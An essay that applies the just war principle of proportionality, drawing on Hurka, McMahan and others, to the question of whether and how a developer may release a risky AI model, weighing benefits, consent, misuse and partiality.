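# Using the ethics of war's proportionality test to decide whether to release a risky AI model

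## What proportionality means in war, and what a release decision involves

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use its AI model. The developer can open the model to the public, limit it to selected users or uses (a restricted release), delay, or keep the model inside the company. Governments face a version of the same choice where they have the power to permit or block a release. The choice is hard when the same capability can be used for good or harm. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software helps maintainers repair them, but it also helps intruders exploit them before they are repaired. If the worst uses could kill many people, the developer has to judge whether the benefits justify a danger that falls largely on others, most of whom had no say in the decision.

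Leaders who consider going to war face a roughly similar problem. One of the limits that the ethics of war places on them is proportionality, which requires that an act's harms not be excessive in relation to its relevant benefits. Philosophers and lawyers developed this requirement for invasions, bombings and self-defence. No established body of work extends it to the release of AI models, so anyone who uses it there is arguing by analogy.

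### Going to war and fighting it

Just war theory, the most widely accepted account of the morality of war, has two parts. The first, jus ad bellum, covers the decision to go to war and applies to political leaders. Its usual conditions are a just cause (an aim that can justify war, such as resisting aggression), a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable hope of success, last resort and proportionality. The second, jus in bello, covers conduct during war. It requires soldiers to aim only at military targets and avoid unnecessary harm, and it also includes a proportionality condition.

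The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), illustrates the first level with the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The invasion gave the NATO countries a just cause for war, but most people think that a military defence of Czechoslovakia would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. Two features of the case carry over to AI. A serious risk of nuclear war was enough, so nobody had to show that it would follow. The possible catastrophe also mattered to NATO's decision even though it would have come about through a further choice by Soviet leaders.

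Hurka illustrates the second level with a munitions factory. An air force may bomb a vital factory even though a few civilians nearby will unavoidably die, but it may not kill thousands of civilians as a side effect of achieving a trivial military goal. The pilots aim at a military target in both cases, but the cases differ in the amount of harm and the importance of the goal.

International law contains a written version of this second condition. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if its foreseeable side effects on civilians, whether deaths, injuries, property damage or a combination of these, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Hurka points out that its army's field manual has very similar wording.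 According to *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), the rule is also customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

*The Principle of Proportionality* (2023), a short guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross to the rule as it applies to cyber attacks, explains the terms. "Concrete" excludes speculative or general benefits, and "direct" excludes those that are remote or depend on some intervening agency. The attacker must also count indirect harm if it is foreseeable, such as the failure of services that rely on a disabled computer system. Harm is foreseeable if a "reasonable commander" would foresee it, meaning a trained and experienced person who uses in good faith all the information reasonably available, including technical advice.

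The rule therefore depends on what a decision-maker could expect. Hurka calls this the subjective version of proportionality, as opposed to an objective version that depends on actual effects. A developer choosing whether to release a model can use only the subjective version. The duty continues after the decision is made. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, commanders must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive.

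The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, objects to the legal wording because military advantage has no value in itself. Its value depends on the aim it serves, and an unjust side's advantage serves a bad aim. In his example, an attack would raise the chance of victory by one percent and kill a certain number of innocent people. That number might be far too high in the Falklands War of 1982, between Britain and Argentina, but acceptable in the war against Nazi Germany. A rule that weighs deaths only against military advantage has to treat the two attacks alike. The usual defence of the rule is practical. Soldiers on an unjust side rarely believe that their side is unjust, so a standard that both sides think they can meet may restrain both. That is a reasonable ground for a law of war, but it gives a developer no reason to weigh deaths against a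 proxy, such as a lead over competitors, instead of the good the release would do.

Releasing a model looks more like going to war than like carrying out a single attack. One decision makes many later acts possible, most of them by other people, and it may be impossible to undo. This is clearest when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for anyone to download. Smaller choices after a release, such as whether to connect the model to a new tool, are closer to acts within a war.

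### Necessity, and who suffers the harm

Just war theory has a second condition about harm, necessity, which lawyers in particular often conflate with proportionality. Necessity requires that no less harmful alternative would serve the same aim well enough. When applied to the decision to go to war, it is called last resort. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan distinguishes the two conditions by what an act is compared with. We judge necessity by comparing the act with other means to the same end, and proportionality by comparing it with doing nothing about the threat. What counts as "doing nothing" is a separate problem.

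An act can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the only way to avoid a vicious pinch is to kill the person about to pinch you. The killing is necessary, because nothing milder will work, but it is still wildly disproportionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war gives the reverse case, in which killing someone who threatens your life is proportionate but unnecessary because you could stop him by knocking him out.

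McMahan adds that someone whose defensive act is merely unnecessary has another way to avoid the harm, while someone whose only effective defence is disproportionate has to put up with it. Likewise, if a full release of a model fails only on necessity, a restricted release or a delay would secure the benefits well enough at less risk. If every form of release is disproportionate, the developer must forgo the benefits. Hurka prefers to treat last resort as a comparative kind of proportionality, in which one runs the same calculation for war and for each alternative and picks the best result. The substance is much the same either way, but separate names make it easier to see which remedy applies to a release that fails one of the tests.

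Proportionality also depends on who suffers. A person is liable to a harm if, through his own conduct, he has lost the right not to suffer it. McMahan explains the idea with a runaway trolley that will kill five innocent people unless somebody topples a woman off a bridge into its path. Most people think it would be wrong to topple her, but they change their minds when they learn that she set the trolley going out of malice and is standing on the bridge to watch the deaths. Because her wrongdoing has made somebody's death unavoidable, justice requires that she be the one to die.

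Liability has limits, as the pinch example shows, and McMahan bases the first of his two kinds of proportionality on them. Narrow proportionality concerns people who are liable to some harm, deserve it or have consented to it, and an act is disproportionate in this sense if it harms them more than that. Wide proportionality concerns harm to everyone else, including bystanders and, in war, most civilians. Traditional just war theory places no proportionality limit on harm to enemy soldiers, so both of its proportionality conditions are wide.

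An act that fails narrow proportionality may still be permissible, because the excess harm to the attacker may be justifiable on the same grounds as harm to a bystander would be. Failing wide proportionality, however, makes an act impermissible. In McMahan's view, the justification for harming bystanders is a last resort, so no other justification remains if it fails.

Wide proportionality applies to most of the grave harm that a released model might do. If an intruder shuts down a hospital's computers, for example, the patients have not forfeited any rights or agreed to the risk. Narrow proportionality applies to users who knowingly accept a danger to themselves, because they have consented to it. It also applies to criminals harmed by their own misuse of the model, if their conduct makes them liable to that harm. Neither group is likely to account for much of the harm in a catastrophe.

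### How much greater the good must be

Harming people who are not liable to be harmed requires what philosophers call a lesser-evil justification, namely that the harm is permissible because it prevents substantially greater harm. If the harm prevented did not have to be substantially greater, a person's right to life would give way whenever killing him prevented slightly more harm than it caused.

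The standard example is another trolley case, in which a trolley is heading for five people and an engineer can turn it onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Many people think the engineer may turn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that doing so overrides the workman's right not to be killed, which he still has. Because he keeps this right, the good must exceed the harm by a wide margin. This also explains the common view that the victims of such acts are owed compensation. McMahan expresses the point as a constraint against harming people that is stronger than any constraint against allowing them to come to equal harm. It follows, according to McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016), that a person under attack may not save his own life by an act that also kills an innocent bystander, because death would not be substantially less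 bad for the bystander than for him.

A symbol makes the margin easier to handle. Let B stand for the relevant benefits of an act and H for the harms it does to people who are not liable to them, with both adjusted for how likely they are. The act is proportionate in the wide sense only if

B ≥ k × H

where k, the required margin, is the number of times larger than the harms the benefits must be. On a lesser-evil view k is greater than one. The cases above suggest a rough range for deaths caused as a side effect. One life saved for one life taken is too little, so k is above one; anybody who thinks the engineer may turn the trolley is committed to a k of five or less in that case.

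Philosophers have not settled on a figure, and McMahan's account implies that there is no single one. On his account, the standard depends on whether the person harmed is also the one who benefits, whether the harm is a means to the good or a side effect of it, whether one person bears the whole harm or many share it, and whether the good consists in preventing harm or in making people better off. Some of these factors favour a developer, who does not use anyone's death as a means. Others count against release, because the people who gain from a model only partly overlap with those it endangers, and much of what a model offers is improvement rather than prevention of harm. One would expect k to be higher for a model used mainly to save office workers time than for one that helps doctors prevent deaths.

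Some writers on war would set the margin lower. Hurka cites James Turner Johnson, who asks only that a war's total good outweigh its total evil, which makes k equal to one. Douglas Lackey goes further and counts a war for a just cause as proportionate unless it does "a great deal more harm than good", which puts k below one. But both count every harm a war causes, including the deaths of enemy soldiers who may be liable to be killed. A low margin is easier to accept when the total includes those deaths than when it includes only harm to bystanders. Nearly all the serious harm from a release would fall on bystanders, so McMahan's reasons for a margin above one seem stronger in that case.

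### Two other tests that resemble this one

Plain cost-benefit analysis adds up all the good and bad effects of an act and approves it if the balance is favourable, or if it is better than that of any other option. Suppose that releasing a model would save 300 lives and cause the deaths of 200 people who are not liable. Release then comes out ahead of no release by 100 lives. But if k is two, the benefits must be at least twice the harms, or 400 lives, so the release is disproportionate. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) identifies two further differences from cost-benefit analysis: some kinds of benefit do not count towards justifying a war, and others count only if they come about in the right way.

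Proportionality can also be more lenient than a strict cost-benefit view. The money the United States spent on the Gulf War of 1991 might have done more good as development aid to Africa. If so, the war was wrong on a strict cost-benefit view. Hurka denies that this bears on either proportionality or last resort, because aid to Africa was not another way of getting Iraq out of Kuwait. By the same reasoning, a developer need not show that building and releasing a model was the best use of its money.

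European Union law has a different test that is also called proportionality. A public measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary (no less restrictive measure would be equally effective) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the safety evaluations that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. One of its examples is a choice among three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the stretch of code in which the testers have planted a flaw. If the model fails even with this help, it is probably not dangerous in this respect, but success proves little. BountyBench and CyberGym are more realistic and more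 expensive. A regulator might ask for HonestCyberEval first and for the others only if signs of higher risk appear.

This principle weighs the burden an evaluation places on the company against the information it yields. It cannot settle whether the company should release the model, since a developer could run proportionate tests and then make a disproportionate release. The defaults also differ, because a regulatory measure is balanced unless its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, while an act that endangers bystanders is disproportionate unless its benefits substantially outweigh the harm. That difference seems right, given that testing costs matter less than strangers' lives. The two tests are still connected, because evaluations supply much of the evidence for estimating H.

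### What it takes to discipline a decision

A test disciplines a release decision if it forbids some releases the decision-maker would otherwise approve, for reasons others can check.

The first half of this standard is needed because a sound test can still change nothing. A developer eager to release might choose its list of benefits, its estimate of the danger and its value of k so that the model always passes, then use the language of proportionality to justify a decision it had already made. The second half rules out verdicts given without reasons. A chief executive who withholds a model because it feels too dangerous may well be right, but nobody outside the company can tell how the executive reached that judgment, or whether the company would stick to it after a bad financial quarter. To check the judgment, outsiders need to see which benefits and harms the developer counted, what it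 compared the release with, what margin it required and what evidence it had.

Neither half requires precise numbers. The chance of nuclear war and the scale of the destruction are enough to reject a war over Czechoslovakia without a calculation, and anyone can dispute those grounds. But Hurka warns that he cannot offer conditions that people could apply mechanically. The facts are often in dispute, and even when they are not, different formulations of proportionality give different answers. A developer that means to be bound by the test would have to choose a formulation before knowing which answer each one gives.

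## Which benefits can count in favour of release

Whether a release is proportionate depends heavily on what goes into B, the relevant benefits. A developer might cite patched software, new medicines, economic growth, its own revenue, its country's lead over rivals and a better understanding of AI safety. If all six count, together they may outweigh a serious chance of mass death, but if only one or two count, a much smaller danger could rule the release out. Wars raise the same problem because they too can have useful side effects.

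### Goods tied to a just cause

Hurka denies that economic benefits can make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. Suppose a country has a just cause for war and is also in a recession. Fighting would end the recession at home and abroad, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. Hurka accepts that this benefit would be real, but writes, "Killing cannot be justified by merely economic goods." He takes the same view of a war that would boost scientific research and so bring forward technologies such as nuclear power. The research example is the closest to AI, since faster science is one of the main benefits people expect from AI.

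The restriction applies almost entirely to benefits. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka treats most types of harm as relevant, so damage to the world economy counts against a war even though an economic boost does not count in its favour.

On Hurka's view, the relevant benefits are the goods contained in the war's just causes, which are of two types. An independent just cause, such as resisting aggression or stopping genocide, can justify war by itself. A conditional just cause, such as deterring future aggression, becomes a legitimate aim and adds to the relevant benefits only once an independent cause exists. The Falkland Islands had so few inhabitants that recovering them may not have been worth the deaths, and deterring other aggressors may have done more to make Britain's war proportionate. Similarly, most people would say that the Taliban's oppression of Afghan women did not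 by itself justify an invasion. But it strengthened the case for one after the Taliban had harboured terrorists.

Hurka compares this with criminal punishment. A court may not imprison a man merely because he is likely to commit a crime, but once it has convicted him, it may consider how to stop him from offending again and how to deter others. On this view, Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, because Iraq's weapons were then only a possible future threat.

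Economic benefits can still count if achieving the just cause itself produces them. Suppose that in 1990 Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait, and had used their oil to drive up the world price. Hurka thinks that preventing the economic damage would then have strengthened the case for war, because ending the occupations, which was the just cause, would itself have prevented it. Ending a recession through war doesn't count, because the benefit comes from military production, which is only a means to victory. Hurka applies the same idea to the Gulf War of 1991, which helped bring about the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians. The peace talks grew out of contacts within the coalition that fought Iraq. Since the coalition was also only a means to victory, the hope of peace in Palestine could not have helped to justify the war.

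Hurka proposes this causal distinction tentatively, and it has exceptions. Citizens' pleasure in a victory does not count even when it results from achieving the just cause. The source of the harm also matters. If a country had merely exercised its legal right to stop exporting its own oil, preventing the resulting recession would not count in favour of attacking it.

### When other good effects count

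In *Proportionality and Just Cause*, McMahan (2014) rejects an argument he made ten years earlier for a similar restriction. He had argued that if only certain goods can justify war, it makes no sense for other goods to help justify it. He now thinks this holds only for harm to people who are liable. An attacker is liable to harm that helps prevent the wrong he is responsible for. He cannot be liable to harm that would strengthen the economy, because he is not to blame for its weakness. But a bystander is not liable to any harm, so liability cannot explain why only some goods may weigh against the harm to her.

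To show that other goods can count, McMahan imagines that American entry into the Second World War had made some Americans poorer and others much richer. The gains could have outweighed the losses, even though neither was related to the just cause. He thinks the same could be true if British civilians had borne the losses and the gains had gone to the French.

*Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) draws a similar contrast. A murderer who attacks someone is liable to defensive killing even if he is a surgeon on whom five patients' lives depend. But suppose a man has to knock over a bystander to save an infant at the edge of a precipice. If the bystander is a surgeon and the bruises would stop her from operating, her patients do count, because the rescuer needs a lesser-evil justification, which takes in a much wider range of consequences than liability does.

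This matters a great deal for AI, because a release normally attacks nobody and most of its potential victims are bystanders. If McMahan is right, the concept of a just cause cannot settle which of the release's benefits count. But he agrees that some goods carry no weight against certain types of harm, and his wartime example weighs financial gains against financial losses, so it gives no reason to think that money could outweigh deaths. In his view, the question is mainly one of justice, about who gets the benefits and who suffers for them.

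The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose work McMahan is discussing, proposes a different limit. She distinguishes an action's aims from its conditions. A condition is something the agent would not act without but is not acting to achieve. Suppose a just cause is important enough to justify 100 civilian deaths as a side effect, but the attack that would achieve it will kill 110 civilians and also save 200 others. Kamm thinks the attack may be permissible, provided that saving the 200 is a condition of it and not an aim. But if a different attack would achieve the just cause with only 100 deaths, the army may not cause ten more in order to save the 200.

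McMahan doubts that the distinction matters this much. If anything, it seems better to intend a good effect than merely to act on condition that it will occur. He also thinks the ten extra deaths could be permissible if saving 200 people would justify them on its own. If he is right, outsiders need to know how many patients a model would help and whom it would endanger, but not whether the developer released it for the sake of patients or of shareholders.

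### Whether a release needs a protective aim

One way to apply Hurka's restriction to AI is to require a protective aim. The argument is that the people a release endangers have done nothing to lose their rights, so only preventing serious harm can justify endangering them. Finding and repairing flaws in widely used software would count in favour of release, but profit, convenience and growth would not. Under Hurka's restriction, an invaded country cannot count the end of a recession in favour of fighting back, so it would be odd if a company that nobody had threatened could count growth in favour of endangering strangers.

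Hurka's causal distinction would apply here too. If a repaired flaw keeps a hospital's computers running, the income the hospital would otherwise have lost is a further relevant benefit, because it results from the protection. The fees the hospital pays the developer would not count, because they result only from the means of providing that protection.

Preventing a rival from deploying a more dangerous system is harder to classify as a benefit. It looks like preventive war, and Hurka thinks a future threat alone cannot justify such a war. But the ban on preventive war protects the country that would be attacked, and a developer does not attack its rival by releasing its own model. The ban therefore seems a poor reason to exclude this benefit. A better reason for caution is that the benefit may be speculative. The developer would have to show that its release would make the rival less likely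 to deploy its system or make that system less harmful.

Alternatively, a release could be seen as an ordinary risky activity. People drive to the cinema knowing that drivers sometimes kill pedestrians. Airlines fly holidaymakers over towns, and regulators approve medicines for merely unpleasant conditions even though a few patients will react badly. We don't require these activities to have a protective aim, and we count pleasure, convenience and income in their favour. If a release is like these activities, the developer may count its everyday benefits too.

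By contrast, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in spring 2023, argues that anyone who builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) bets other people's lives without asking them. AGI means AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The essay argues that the bet would not be justified just because those people would share in the benefits. If someone drugged a short-sighted man in an alley and corrected his eyesight with laser surgery, the good result would not excuse it, because the man had lost the chance to choose. The essay adds that even an AGI that did exactly what its makers wanted could impose their values on billions of people who reject them, and that some states might use force to prevent this.

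One reader commented that the basic argument applies equally to industrialisation, or to any technology that changes the world. The reader thought it might be right in some sense to call industrialisation an act of aggression, but that acting on that view could well have done more harm than good. The reader preferred to argue for slower development from what is distinctive about AI. Armies and police forces might come to depend on systems that are not fit for the purpose. AI may also advance so fast that the world gains little from having it a few months earlier, while laws and institutions fall further behind. A second commenter was inclined to accept the comparison and conclude that slower technological change would have been better in the past too.

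The first reply shows that a lack of consent is not enough to condemn a new technology, unless introducing the steam engine was also wrong, but it does not show that AI is like the steam engine. The eye surgeon could have asked the man in the alley for consent and chose not to, whereas no inventor could have consulted everyone the steam engine would affect. A technology needs some other justification when getting consent is impossible.

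### Risk without consent

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that can be overridden. John Oberdiek also argues for a right against being put at risk, as distinct from a right against harm. The idea has some intuitive support. A family living below an unsafe dam must move or live with the danger, so it has a complaint against the dam's owner even if the dam never breaks.

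A right with no exceptions would make social life impossible. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out, it would forbid driving. Nobody has found a credible way to set a probability of harm below which the right lapses, and it is implausible that such a limit should ignore the benefits. Hansson would instead allow an exposure if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians face some danger from cars, but they also rely on ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive. On this account, everyday benefits count as long as they reach the people who bear the risk.

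*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) reaches a related position from contractualism, the theory that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It defends a version based on each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. Suppose that 50 million people take a vaccine that protects them from a dangerous disease but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them. About 50 will die, yet everyone had good reason to accept the vaccine beforehand. The approach has more difficulty when one group benefits and another bears the risk.

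Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualism can handle ordinary risks. She concludes that many of its principles amount to adding up costs and benefits under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday conduct that imposes some risk on others. Her objection is serious for anyone who wants a rule that respects each individual and still lets society function. It does less to undermine the narrower claim that a risk is easier to justify to people who also gain from it.

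Hansson's and Frick's accounts suggest three considerations for deciding between the two ways of seeing a release. The first is whether the people at risk can expect to gain from it. A farmer who never uses AI may get little from a new model but would be as exposed as anyone to a pandemic started with its help. The second is whether society can control the danger. Road deaths happen in many separate accidents, so insurers can estimate the cost and compensate families, and governments can tighten the rules if deaths rise. A single catastrophe might leave no time to adjust and few people to compensate. The third is who has authorised the activity. Pedestrians do not consent to each passing car, but they can vote for the legislators who set speed limits, and patients can refuse a medicine that a regulator has approved. People outside a developer's country usually can neither vote for the legislators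 who regulate the developer nor refuse the risk.

Because of these differences, the comparison with driving works well for many of the harms a release may cause, such as minor fraud or bad advice, but much less well for mass death. For mass death, something close to the protective requirement seems right, so benefits that merely make life more convenient or some people richer should not count against a serious chance of killing people who would hardly share in them. This is a judgment about fairness, and anyone who thinks that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm will reject it.

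### Calculations that count everything

Some writers place no restriction on benefits and ask how much risk the total would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a planner who wants to maximise everyone's expected wellbeing. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent a year in the recent history of the United States, but every year of using it carries some risk of human extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile if

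δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate puts a year of life at about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v starts at roughly 6. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the cost is 0.06 and the gain is 0.10, and the planner goes ahead. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost rises to 0.12 and the planner never starts. Jones made up both risks for illustration.

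How long the planner continues at 1 percent depends on γ, a number that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, the planner uses the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction for a 57 percent rise in consumption.

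In a second model, the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption, and AI may also help people live longer. Jones supposes it cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also tries an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which the planner would still adopt AI.

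| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they are the same kind of good as the lives at stake. Halving the death rate in Jones's formula while keeping growth at its normal 2 percent still gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 26 percent when γ is 2. Faster growth adds only three percentage points. Under these assumptions, following Hurka in excluding growth would therefore change the answer very little, and much less than excluding new medicines would.

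Jones notes that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction would be worse than that and would accept less risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher limits by concentrating on length of life. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everybody at once. A launch then increases life expectancy if

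(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. With a more modest gain, from 40 years to 60, the same sum gives a limit of about 33 percent.

These figures compare launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while safety improves, and for people who care less about the distant future or about additional years in an already long life. In many of these models, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

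Requiring the expected gain to exceed the expected loss by a large margin lowers the 97 percent limit on the chance of disaster surprisingly little. The expected gain is 1,360 extra years multiplied by the chance of success, and the expected loss is 40 years multiplied by the chance of disaster. If the gain had to be ten times the loss (k = 10), the limit would fall only to about 77 percent. If the extra years did not count at all, the limit would be zero. Which benefits count can therefore matter much more than the choice of k.

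Bostrom's argument has an advantage over a simple appeal to total benefits because the people who bear the risk also stand to gain. Even a child who can expect another 75 years would live longer on average at any risk below about 95 percent. That is the kind of reason Frick looks for. But it depends on the treatments reaching everyone, including the poor, and on people valuing a possible 1,400 years as highly as the calculation requires. Bostrom observes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that might double the time they have left.

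Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. But that patient decides for himself, and Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in return for a life of 1,000 years. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority cannot waive the rights of those it outvotes, but its agreement, unlike a decision by one company's board, would at least resemble the way democracies authorise driving and aviation.

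A developer cannot use either calculation to decide whether to release its next model, because both include the benefits of transformative AI as a whole. Only the part of those benefits that the release brings about can count in its favour.

### Sorting six claimed benefits

The table sets out how each benefit fares if a release needs a protective aim, and if it is an ordinary risky activity.

| Claimed benefit | Protective aim required | Ordinary risky activity |
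|---|---|---|
| Patched software | Counts, along with the losses it prevents | Counts |
| New medicines | Count if disease is a threat of the right kind | Count, especially if they reach the people at risk |
| Economic growth | Does not count, unless it results from preventing harm | Counts, so far as the people at risk share in it |
| Company revenue | Does not count | Counts only as a net gain |
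| National advantage | Counts only as protection against wrongdoing | Counts only after subtracting other countries' losses |
| Safety research | Counts if it reduces a danger that the release did not create | Counts on the same condition |

New medicines are the most important of the disputed cases. Preventing deaths from natural causes should count as a protective aim, even though it doesn't involve resisting a wrong, as a just cause for war does. In Rodin's example, saving an infant from a fall justifies bruising a bystander, although nobody has attacked the infant. A developer would still need evidence that releasing its model would lead to treatments, because a general hope that AI will speed up biology is hard to weigh against the risks.

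Revenue is easy to count twice. If a firm pays $1 million for a model that saves it $3 million, the total gain before the developer's costs is $3 million, $1 million of which goes to the developer. Adding the fee to the firm's savings would wrongly give $4 million. Developers may say that revenue pays for useful work, such as safety research. On Hurka's view that benefit doesn't count, because, like the Oslo Accords, it results from the means and not from the aim. Someone who rejects his distinction can count the research, but not the money that paid for it.

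Whether national advantage counts in favour of release depends on what the country is trying to prevent. If a hostile state is preparing AI-assisted attacks on power stations, stopping them counts because it protects people from a wrong. Losing a market to a foreign company that makes a better product is more like the lawful oil cut-off, where preventing the economic harm did not count. Governments may reasonably give some priority to their own citizens, as McMahan accepts when he discusses economic benefits. That does not entitle them to leave harms to foreigners out of H, the harms the benefits have to outweigh.

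Outside researchers who gain access to a model may discover how to make later systems safer, which is a protective benefit on any view. If they only discover how to contain dangers that this release introduced, their findings reduce the release's own harm. That reduction belongs in the estimate of H and should not be counted again in B.

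## Whose harms count, and how to count misuse by others

Only some of a war's benefits are relevant to its proportionality, but nearly all of its harms are, an imbalance that Hurka compares to a thumb pressed on one side of the scales. For example, the pleasure of soldiers who are eager to fight doesn't count, but the pain of soldiers who would rather stay at home does. *Proportionality and Necessity* mentions one exception among the harms, which is that any sadness an aggressor's citizens feel at losing does not count against defeating them.

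A developer that applied this asymmetry mechanically could hardly release anything. Suppose a translation model saves businesses $50 million and costs translators $10 million in fees. If only the loss counts, the release is disproportionate, which is hard to believe. But Hurka proposes his restriction for acts that kill people. Developers could reasonably let economic gains offset economic losses, as in McMahan's example of Americans whom the Second World War made richer or poorer, but not let any remaining gain offset deaths. Lost income then belongs in H, but it rules out a release only if it exceeds the economic gains.

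### Users, bystanders, workers and future people

The case for discounting harms is strongest for harms to users who accepted a developer's terms. *Proportionality and Necessity* explains the low weight of soldiers' deaths by comparing soldiers with boxers, who permit each other to do in the ring what would be assault outside it. Volunteers for military service have likewise given up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers in a declared war. Conscripts are a harder case. On a "hardline" view, their deaths count no more than volunteers' deaths, because they could have fled the country or gone to jail. On a "softline" view, the weight depends on how voluntarily they enlisted.

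The softline view fits AI better, because some people who use a model may have had much more choice about it than others. A programmer who installs an experimental agent at home, knowing that it may delete files, is like a volunteer. An office worker whose employer requires her to use the same agent is closer to a conscript, even if she clicked "accept". Consent also covers only the risks a user could have understood.

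Harm to people who volunteer for a risk still counts to some extent. If an army can attack either of two equally useful targets, and civilians have volunteered to shield one of them, it should attack the other. Similarly, a developer with two equally useful versions of a model should release the one that is safer for its users, even if they accept the risk.

Harm to criminals counts for less because they are liable to it. Hurka denies that the deaths of suicide bombers can count against a war that provokes their attacks, since the bombers chose to die. A terrorist who poisons himself while following a model's instructions is in much the same position. But the death of a distressed user who takes his own life after a chatbot encourages him should count fully, because he wrongs nobody else and his choice may be far from free.

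Bystanders, including foreigners, have neither consented to harm nor made themselves liable to it, so harm to them counts in full. People who live far from the developer have just as strong a right to life as those nearby, and the only serious argument for counting foreigners less depends on special ties between fellow citizens.

Displaced workers have not consented or made themselves liable either, but losing a job, unlike being killed, does not normally violate a person's rights. A translator, for example, normally has no right to stop others from building a cheaper substitute. Her lost income belongs in H, but the required margin k exists to protect people's rights, so there is little reason to multiply her loss by it. A government may still have good reasons to compensate her.

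Hurka sets no limit on how remote a relevant benefit may be. If a war ended all wars, the peace would count massively in its favour, and he says one could in principle treat harms the same way. On that view, a future person's death in 2080 counts as much as a death tomorrow, apart from the greater uncertainty about whether it will happen.

Hurka also describes a case in which remote harm seems to count for less. A country attacked by its eastern neighbour knows that a successful defence will encourage its western neighbour to arm, which will eventually cause a war further west. Few people would condemn the country for defending itself. But Hurka finds objections based on such remote harm much more persuasive against an outside power that chooses to intervene. A developer resembles the outside power, because nobody has attacked it. If it expects its release to start a dangerous race among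 its rivals, it should count the harm from that race against the release.

### Whether a decision-maker may favour its own people

Hurka argues that a government may give more weight to its own civilians' lives than to those of enemy civilians. He compares this to a father, who may, and should, save his daughter instead of several strangers. Fellow citizens are less close than family, but most people still expect a government to do more for its own poor than for the poor abroad. Hurka concludes that a state at war may save its own civilians even if this kills a somewhat larger number of enemy civilians as a side effect, provided it has no other way to save them.

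The obvious objection is that partiality is permissible when giving benefits but not when causing harm. A father may save his daughter and leave five strangers to die, but he may not kill five strangers to save her.

Hurka replies that this argument would forbid too much. The father may not kill even one stranger to save five daughters, for example by taking the stranger's organs for transplants. If the same rule governed war, a state could not kill a few enemy civilians in the course of saving many of its own, which Hurka finds counterintuitive. He thinks the distinction that matters in war is between targeting people and harming them as a side effect. He imagines a father who can save his daughter from an attacker only by throwing a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks the father may throw it, even if it will kill more than one bystander. The father is still allowed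 less partiality here than when he is choosing whom to rescue. There is some number of strangers whom he could leave to die for his daughter's sake but could not kill, even as a side effect of saving her.

The argument depends on the grenade case, and philosophers disagree about it. Judith Jarvis Thomson denies that one may kill a bystander while defending oneself or a loved one, and McMahan holds the same view about self-defence. Hurka adds that almost all fathers would save their daughter, but that may only show that we would forgive them.

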